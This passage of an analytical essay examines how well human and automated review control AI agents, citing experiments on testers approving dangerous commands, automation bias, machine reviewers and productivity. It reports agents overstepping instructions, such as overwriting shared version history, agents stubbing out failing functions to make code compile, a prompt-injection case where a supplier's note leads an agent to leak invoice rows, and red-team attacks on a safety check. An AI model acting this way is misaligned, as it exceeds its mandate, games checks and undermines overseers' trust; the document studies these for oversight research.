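The companies have nevertheless made voluntary arrangements. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three want their own body modelled on FINRA, through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. Six companies also signed an accord at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the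 year.

On 30 November, Amodei suggested that Congress consider requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. No new law had followed eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

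Some critics doubt that the companies mean it. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, said of an earlier appeal by Anthropic that the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take. The hockey players' votes are better evidence of what they wanted, because nobody gains by pretending in a secret ballot. A chief executive who publicly calls for restraint may hope to win over customers or investors, whether or not a law would give him an advantage over rivals. The delays that Anthropic announced in November are stronger evidence than its essays, because the delays cost it money.

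### Rules that favour large firms

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation for their own benefit. Ya Libnan quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small makers of custom models can't.

Suppose an annual audit costs €200,000. For a firm with 100,000 opportunities a year, this is €2 out of the €89 it earns on each. For a firm with 2,000 opportunities, it is €100 each, more than the firm earns on them. Anthropic's policy favours sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but an exempt firm can act at machine speed while its larger competitors wait for their reviewers. With AI delegates, a firm of five people might handle as many orders as a firm of five hundred, so an exemption based on staff numbers could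 exclude the fastest rival from the law. An exemption based on the number of decisions a firm's delegates make would end as the firm took business from the others.

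## Does human review catch a delegate's mistakes?

A law that makes every firm review its delegate's decisions helps only if the reviewers catch mistakes. In the two-firm example, which used invented costs, a reviewer had to stop at least a quarter of the bad decisions to be worth employing. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an automated check would become the default in Claude Code, it published a test of how often people stop bad decisions.

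### One dangerous command

A coding agent works largely by running commands on a computer. Most are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but a few can do lasting damage, such as wiping a database. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, a request to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about.

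Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check, which is itself an AI model, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

People refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. If a firm had also had people like these review the commands the check allowed, it would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although this is based on only six refusals.

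Testers also did worse later in long sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the check did equally well throughout. Even the early rate is below the 25% needed in the two-firm example.

The exact numbers are open to doubt. Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make the check the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wiped database would not have hurt them, and a developer protecting her own project might look harder. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which a firm would need to know to judge the value of their review. But the gap is very large. Even if developers caught dangerous commands at three times the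 rate when working on their own code, they would still catch only about 41%.

### Approval in everyday use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of how well people review, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests turned off.

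*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the 80, the request showed a command whose effects the user could not judge. One request was to run a routine-looking setup script, and approving it allowed whatever code the script contained.

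Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

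This is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagged sessions are also not a random sample. If, for example, the safety system had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 5% of automated ones, serious harm would have turned up in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.12% of all automated ones, reversing the comparison.

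### Why people stop checking

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. The testers who approved a dangerous command made an error of commission. A buyer who reads only the orders her software flags risks errors of omission.

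Experts are prone to this too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists with AI advice judged whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their first answer to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

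People are also less likely to correct a machine when correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A purchasing firm's buyer can approve an order with one click, but may have to find another supplier after refusing one.

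From the reviewer's point of view, inattention can make sense. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and a proper check takes thirty seconds, she spends more than eight hours checking for each dangerous request she finds, even if she misses none. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research from aviation, medicine and the military, which explained automation bias by how people divide their limited attention. People skipped checks most when they had a lot else to think about, as a programmer does when she approves commands in the middle of her own work. She may not realise that she has stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that they often didn't notice their lapses.

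In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described much of this in factories and aircraft cockpits. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Factories sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A buyer who has to sign each order can likewise sign without noticing what it says.

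Bainbridge also thought the job itself made no sense. A firm installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the computer is faster and weighs more factors, the operator can't check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The operator also has to be ready to take over in an emergency. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to step in hasn't had that preparation and is also out of practice.

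Bainbridge worried that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Something similar may be happening in software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who use agents struggle to review the code the agents write, and that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, even though passing tests can rule out only the mistakes that the tests cover.

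### Keeping reviewers alert

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, such as rotating reviewers and keeping them in practice, rest on evidence of varying strength. Applied to the purchasing firm's buyer, the main ones look like this:

| Remedy | What the firm would do | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Have her note which supplier she would choose before she sees the delegate's choice | In experiments, people then relied less on the machine, though they may dislike the procedure |
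| Practice | Have her place some orders herself every week | Practised plant operators changed a process smoothly, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting |
| Breaks and rotation | Let her review only in short spells | The half-hour limit on attention, and the decline during Claude Code sessions |
| Planted mistakes | Slip in bad orders, then rest or retrain her if she misses them | Anthropic's test shows that planted commands expose weak review, but not that retraining cures it |
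| Tracking approvals | Notice if she takes less and less time while approving as much as ever | Ancker and others' research on repeated alerts in a clinical computer system |
| Separate roles | Choose someone who gains nothing when an order goes through | Sterz and others' analysis of what oversight requires, which is not an experiment |

This evidence is much stronger on how attention fails than on whether any remedy keeps people effective for months as reviewers of AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues expect no single measure to be enough, and some remedies have drawbacks. Tracking approvals is a form of workplace surveillance, and a buyer who knows the firm is timing her can leave each order open for a minute while she reads something else. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A firm could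 reduce that problem by telling the buyer afterwards which orders it had planted.

Evidence is mixed on whether better explanations from the delegate help reviewers catch its mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

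Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine gives its user a document to judge, while an agent's user has to keep track of a long plan as the agent carries it out. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people's habits to keep up.

### What experiments on human–AI teams found

Anthropic's test measured whether people stop one kind of mistake. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of hundreds of experiments on the broader question of whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. They had done the same in 2024 for an earlier generation of AI. They measure each difference by Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

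| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means that the average team does better than about 70% of people working alone. The −0.35 means that the average team does better than only about 36% of performances by the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The second comparison uses the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. It is a demanding comparison because the stronger performer in any one experiment may have been partly lucky, and a firm may not know in advance which is stronger.

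Results also varied a lot around the average. In the 2024 analysis, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams beat both members by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that teams did worse on average at making decisions and better at creating things, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other differences between the experiments might explain this.

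In one medical trial, doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but doctors with AI showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. Doctors can trust AI too little or too much. Radiologists in another study gave correct AI predictions too little weight, while the pathologists sometimes gave up their own right answers.

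Approval before action is a form of teamwork in which the delegate proposes and the person can refuse. These results suggest that review will often lower average performance when the delegate is better at the task than its reviewer. But average performance may be the wrong measure. If a buyer refuses three good orders worth €100 each and a bad one that would have cost €10,000, three of her four refusals are wrong, yet she has saved the firm €9,700. In Overman and Bayati's grid world, an overseer worse at the task than the agent still kept it out of the lava. The case for a weak reviewer depends on her catching rare disasters, which the tired testers in Anthropic's study mostly failed to do.

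### Few large choices and many small ones

Claude Code users refuse 3% of single requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval before it starts work. A plan replaces many small requests with one large one, and a user can usually tell whether the plan is what she wants, though she may not know what a particular command does.

This does not prove that people catch more mistakes in plans. Nobody planted flawed plans, and a user may reject a sound one because she prefers another approach. But in these cases her judgement does change what the agent does, which effective control requires. Control is weaker after the plan review, because some developers assume that the agent will follow the plan exactly.

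*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better permission request makes a small choice easier to judge. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

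They gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions, and divided them among four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of that action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
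| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but the benefit of the last addition, stating the consequence, is less certain. After adjustment, its likely effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When the violation ran through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the third design, which left out the consequence, and 7 of 30 with the fourth, which stated it. Someone who answers a hundred requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the fullest design, compared with 27 with the bare description.

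Even with the bare description, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. The tasks were different, but unsafe requests were also more common in this experiment. Half of the requests were unsafe, and each person answered at most twelve after two practice requests. In Anthropic's test, a single dangerous command could come after dozens of harmless ones. An experiment in which mistakes are common probably overstates how well reviewers would do at work.

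Asking for approval less often does not solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or posting publicly that she was travelling. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group saw only ten requests, because an AI model let the other actions through. This was exception-based review with a filter that caught all seven overreaching actions, yet the group blocked only 53.9% of them.

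A third group wrote its own standing rules, choosing to allow, forbid or be asked about four kinds of action. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Participants chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Some of these approvals were probably sincere. For example, almost everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan counts as overreach but many travellers would count as help. The third group also included some later recruits whom Yan did not assign at random. Still, people in all three groups reported feeling well in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to what a reviewer stops.

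The evidence favours having the purchasing firm's manager decide which suppliers to use and whether to buy a €100,000 press, but not having a buyer approve four hundred orders for seals a day. The large decisions are rare enough for her to study each one, and she knows what the firm wants from them. To catch a bad order among the four hundred, she needs a safeguard other than approval by a tired buyer.

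### When one machine checks another

OpenAI and Anthropic use a second AI as the reviewer. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the Auto-review feature has a separate agent decide whether a risky action may go ahead. OpenAI separates the two because the agent doing the work is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the action. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action.

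According to OpenAI, sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and the machine reviewer approves about 99% of the requests that reach it. Claude Code's human users approve 97%, but an approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well a reviewer, human or machine, catches mistakes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, which shows that people do sometimes catch these oversteps.

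In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. Such an agent is trying to help but goes too far, as an intent-aligned delegate can. Whether the principal would have agreed is also the question that she could answer best.

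A better reviewer may still let more mistakes through in total, because it allows the delegate to do more. Suppose a team runs 1,000 commands a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If human reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands, about 0.86 get through each day. A check that misses 17% would let through 0.17. But if the agents run more than about five times as many commands once nobody has to approve them, more dangerous commands get through than before.

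Two AI models may also miss the same mistakes. *AutoAnalysis* runs this risk because AI agents chose its papers and extracted the figures. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from a different family of models check others. The agents mostly agreed, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families can still make similar mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* asks whether AI models that audit software rely too much on assurances from the scanning programs they use, which would be automation bias in the reviewer.

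Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm isn't working. The best available answer is to test the alarm on problems with known answers, preferably set by someone else. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, attacked Anthropic's check and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic would have found it hard to show this convincingly on its own.

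How much control the principal keeps depends on what she does before and after the delegate acts. Baum and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's five tasks: planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. A machine reviewer takes over monitoring and most of the intervening. The principal can still plan, instruct and learn. If she changes the rules when the results are not what she wanted, she has effective control over what the delegate usually does. She has almost no control over today's order unless the reviewer passes it to her.

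However, the instructions may not be her own. In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the part of the reviewer's instructions on how to interpret commands and users' wishes. Users can add which systems they trust, what to block and what to allow, or they can keep the default settings. A firm that keeps the defaults relies on its supplier's judgment of which actions are dangerous. Yan's participants were reluctant to write firm rules even when they had only four to set.

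A machine reviewer of this kind also checks for harm and unauthorised actions. The bicycle shop's agent dropped 1,800 parts for old bicycles. Each deletion was harmless by itself and within the agent's mandate, so a machine reviewer would probably have approved them all.

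## What review costs in speed and output

Review takes time whether or not it catches mistakes. How much speed and output a firm loses depends on how many of the delegate's decisions the reviewer checks, how long she spends on each, and whether the delegate can do other work while it waits.

Suppose a firm's agents propose 200 actions an hour and a person needs three minutes to check each one, so she can check 20 an hour. Reviewing every action would take ten people working without a pause. Reviewing 10% would take one person's full time, and reviewing 1% would take her six minutes of each hour.

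A firm needs more people than this division suggests, because requests arrive unevenly. When three come in together, two of them wait, and the reviewer can't get back the minutes when she had nothing to do. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the delay. Assume that requests arrive at random, and that most reviews take less than three minutes but a few take much longer. If reviews fill a share ρ of her time, a new request finds on average ρ/(1 − ρ) requests ahead of it, counting the one she is working on. It therefore gets its decision after an average of 3/(1 − ρ) minutes:

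| Requests an hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising the load from 16 requests an hour to 18 doubles the delay, and one more request an hour doubles it again. Hiring shortens the delay a great deal. Two people who share 20 requests an hour decide each in about four minutes. Eleven people can handle all 200 an hour in about five minutes each, but the firm then has to pay eleven reviewers.

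Delays reduce output the most when an agent can't continue without an answer. An agent that takes 18 seconds per action completes 200 actions an hour without review. If it has to wait three minutes for approval every time, it completes 18, even with a reviewer who is always free. If one action in ten needs approval, it completes 100, and if one in a hundred does, 182. When one in ten needs approval, making the agent twice as fast raises its output only to 133, and an agent that took no time at all would still be limited to 200. As agents get faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time.

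All this assumes that each review takes three minutes. A reviewer with a long queue can clear it by spending thirty seconds on each request, but she is then less likely to notice a bad one.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company with several hundred engineers as such a queue built up. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year. He measured productivity in *pull requests*, which are batches of changes to a program that a developer submits for checking before they join the shared code.

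The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. AI probably explains only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months, and their main estimate is a 46% increase. The tools weren't assigned at random, and two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because it grows with use.

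The company also had more active developers, so its total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Applying the reported review rates to that growth gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests of early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
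| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI review programs took on the extra work, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

Waiting times changed much as the queue arithmetic predicts. Before the surge, one in ten pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from the first change to merging into the shared code. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped human review.

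He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These measures miss faults that take months to appear. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms will probably gain less.

Review was the bottleneck at this company, which got past it by sending a smaller share of its work to reviewers. The company was responding to its own management's target, so review can decline before a company loses any customers to a rival.

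Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. In a typical quarter, the share of pull requests that another person reviewed was about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones than for the rest. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very productive people may account for it.

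Reviewers are also using AI to work faster. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes to look at. This shortens the three minutes of review, but automation bias may lead reviewers to miss problems the AI doesn't flag.

### From code to software that people use

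More pull requests do not necessarily mean more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

Developers who used everything from autocomplete to agents that work alone wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions).

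Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that code X and human effort H count equally at one stage. Output is then

(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

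If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Human effort in this model includes code review and the other work of preparing software for release, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the lost gain is due to review.

Demand may impose another limit. Demirer and colleagues also studied four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, sharply more on some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any marketplace, and a larger share of these apps fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Either way, a developer who dropped review to publish more apps would have gained few users. The data exclude software that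 businesses buy or build for themselves, for which demand may differ.

### What automatic approval adds

The studies by He and Demirer compare work with and without AI, so they don't measure what a firm that already has agents gains by no longer approving their actions. Anthropic says that among business-plan customers that adopted Claude Code's automated check, people who use it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests).

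Anthropic describes no control for differences between the developers who chose each mode. Suppose that keen developers submit 20 pull requests a month and others submit 16, whatever mode they use. If only the keen ones switch to the automated check, its users will submit 25% more even though the check has no effect. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were already far more productive than their colleagues before adopting the tools. Teams may also use the two modes for different work, as in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. An experiment that assigned the mode at random would show whether the check itself raises output, and Anthropic has enough users to run one.

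Even if the whole 25% is real, it measures the effect of approving an agent's actions one by one, and a firm can stop doing that while keeping human review. Engineers at Adobe and at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, let agents work without interruption and then review the finished pull requests. The equivalent in the first purchasing firm would be letting the agent collect quotes and negotiate alone while the buyer still approved the order.

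### A million lines under one engineer

In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner removed most of the human code review from a much larger job, translating Bun from one programming language to another. Bun, which he created, runs software written in JavaScript and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he did the translation with a model that Anthropic had not yet released. It took eleven days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

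The translation added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a careful person would need more than 2,000 hours to read them once, or about a year of full-time work. Having people review every line would therefore have used up most of the time saved.

Sumner put his own effort into the instructions and the process. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from the old language into the new one, read the resulting guide, and tried it on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others checked it for faults. He watched the results and corrected the process when they went wrong. When the agents were told to make the code compile, they began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the copies that checked the work, and the problem stopped within hours.

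He merged the new version only after it had passed the existing tests, more than a million automatic checks, on every platform. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs that it was already running on millions of devices as part of Claude Code.

Few jobs suit this method so well. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and the tests could be used unchanged because they didn't depend on the language the program was written in. A purchasing agent has no earlier version of an order to compare with the new one. Sumner also says that without AI he would have kept fixing faults one at a time instead of spending a year on the rewrite. The eleven days therefore gave Bun a rewrite it would not otherwise have had, and it is hard to say how much of a lead over competitors that represents.

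### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its agents to see whether people supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent at about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

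Some of the increase may only reflect the time people took to change a setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected the data. People who dislike working with the agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Experienced users still control the direction of the work, but they have less protection against a single disastrous action, because an interruption can't undo a command that has already wiped a database.

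Agents also do more per instruction for people who know the task well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI to classify about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An instruction led to about five actions by the agent when the person knew little about the task and about twelve when the person was an expert. Much of the difference reflects the kinds of work that experts do. When Anthropic compared similar work, each step up its five-level scale of expertise added about 9%, or roughly 40% from bottom to top.

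The number of actions each instruction leads to affects whether a person can keep up with the agents. Suppose agents take 200 actions an hour and a person spends three minutes on each instruction and its results. Someone whose instructions lead to five actions each has two hours of work for every hour the agents run. An expert whose instructions lead to twelve has 50 minutes of work and can just keep up, provided that judging twelve actions together takes no longer than judging five.

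Developers don't want to give up every check. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched their agents' output and stepped in when needed. 65% said agents should stop and consult them about changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% said agents should do so when instructions are unclear. The freedom they gave agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. So a firm that leaves the choice to its staff may get careful review from one developer and almost none from another, even on the same kind of code.

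### Extra output and extra profit

The competitive view depends on how much of the extra output from dropping review becomes business taken from firms that keep it. He and colleagues counted pull requests, not sales. Demirer and colleagues measured releases and app use, which are closer to market outcomes, but they compared developers with and without AI, not firms with and without review.

As a rough calculation, suppose two firms start with equal output and equal shares of a fixed market, and customers divide their business in proportion to what each firm produces. If one firm drops review and produces 25% more, the other's share falls from 50% to 44.4%, so it loses about 11% of its business. That is just below the 12.4% loss at which a lone reviewer drops review in the two-firm example with invented numbers. If half of Anthropic's 25% figure reflects who chose the mode rather than the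 mode's effect, the loss is about 6%. If the gain in pull requests shrinks before it reaches customers as much as the gain in commits did in Demirer's study, from 180% to 30%, the firm has only about 4% more to sell. Its rival then loses about 2%, and both firms in the example would keep reviewing.

Profit could grow even if market share doesn't, because the extra output is cheap. The company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. Their main estimate implies about ten extra pull requests per developer a month, at less than $90 each in fees. The company gains if the extra pull requests bring in more than that, after the cost of checking and maintaining them. If rivals have the same tools and cut their prices, customers will get much of the gain.

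The calculation greatly understates the disadvantage of human review when customers don't divide their business in proportion to output. The second purchasing firm's agent won the whole batch of discounted seals by answering first, although its output wasn't 25% higher.

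## Markets that already run at machine speed

Stock exchanges use the same rule that got the second purchasing firm its discounted seals. Among traders who offer the same price, the one whose order arrives first gets the trade. The rule dates from floor trading, when it mattered less because everyone was about equally slow. People still handled most trades in financial markets in the early 2000s. Shares, futures and currencies now trade almost entirely electronically, although no law required firms to stop approving trades one by one.

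### How approval disappeared

Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for £10.00, and news then makes it worth £10.03. Until he withdraws the offer, anyone can buy from him and make 3p a share. If he needs ten seconds to approve a new price and his rivals' computers can respond in a thousandth of a second, he loses money whenever such news arrives. He can let software change his prices, charge everyone more to cover the losses, or stop quoting prices.

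Traders use the term *latency arbitrage* for profit from acting first on information that everyone can see at about the same moment, which takes a faster computer rather than special insight. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied it in two investments that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract and a fund. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a minute or an hour. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the link disappears at a thousandth of a second because one price moves before the other. A fast enough trader can then buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one.

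The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. Competition shortened the gaps but hardly changed the profit on each unit traded, which stayed at a median of about 0.08 index points, so firms kept paying for more speed. Budish and colleagues estimate that this one trade is worth about $75 million a year. Even in 2005, the typical gap closed before a person could react, let alone approve an order.

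### Races of 46 millionths of a second

An exchange's public record shows who traded, but not who tried to trade and arrived too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders sent to and received from the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and they acted too close together for the later one to have been reacting to the earlier one.

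Each of the hundred largest shares had a race about once a minute. The median gap between the winner and the first loser was 46 microseconds (millionths of a second), the average was 79, and the most common was between 5 and 10. One share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day but accounted for about 22% of its trading by value.

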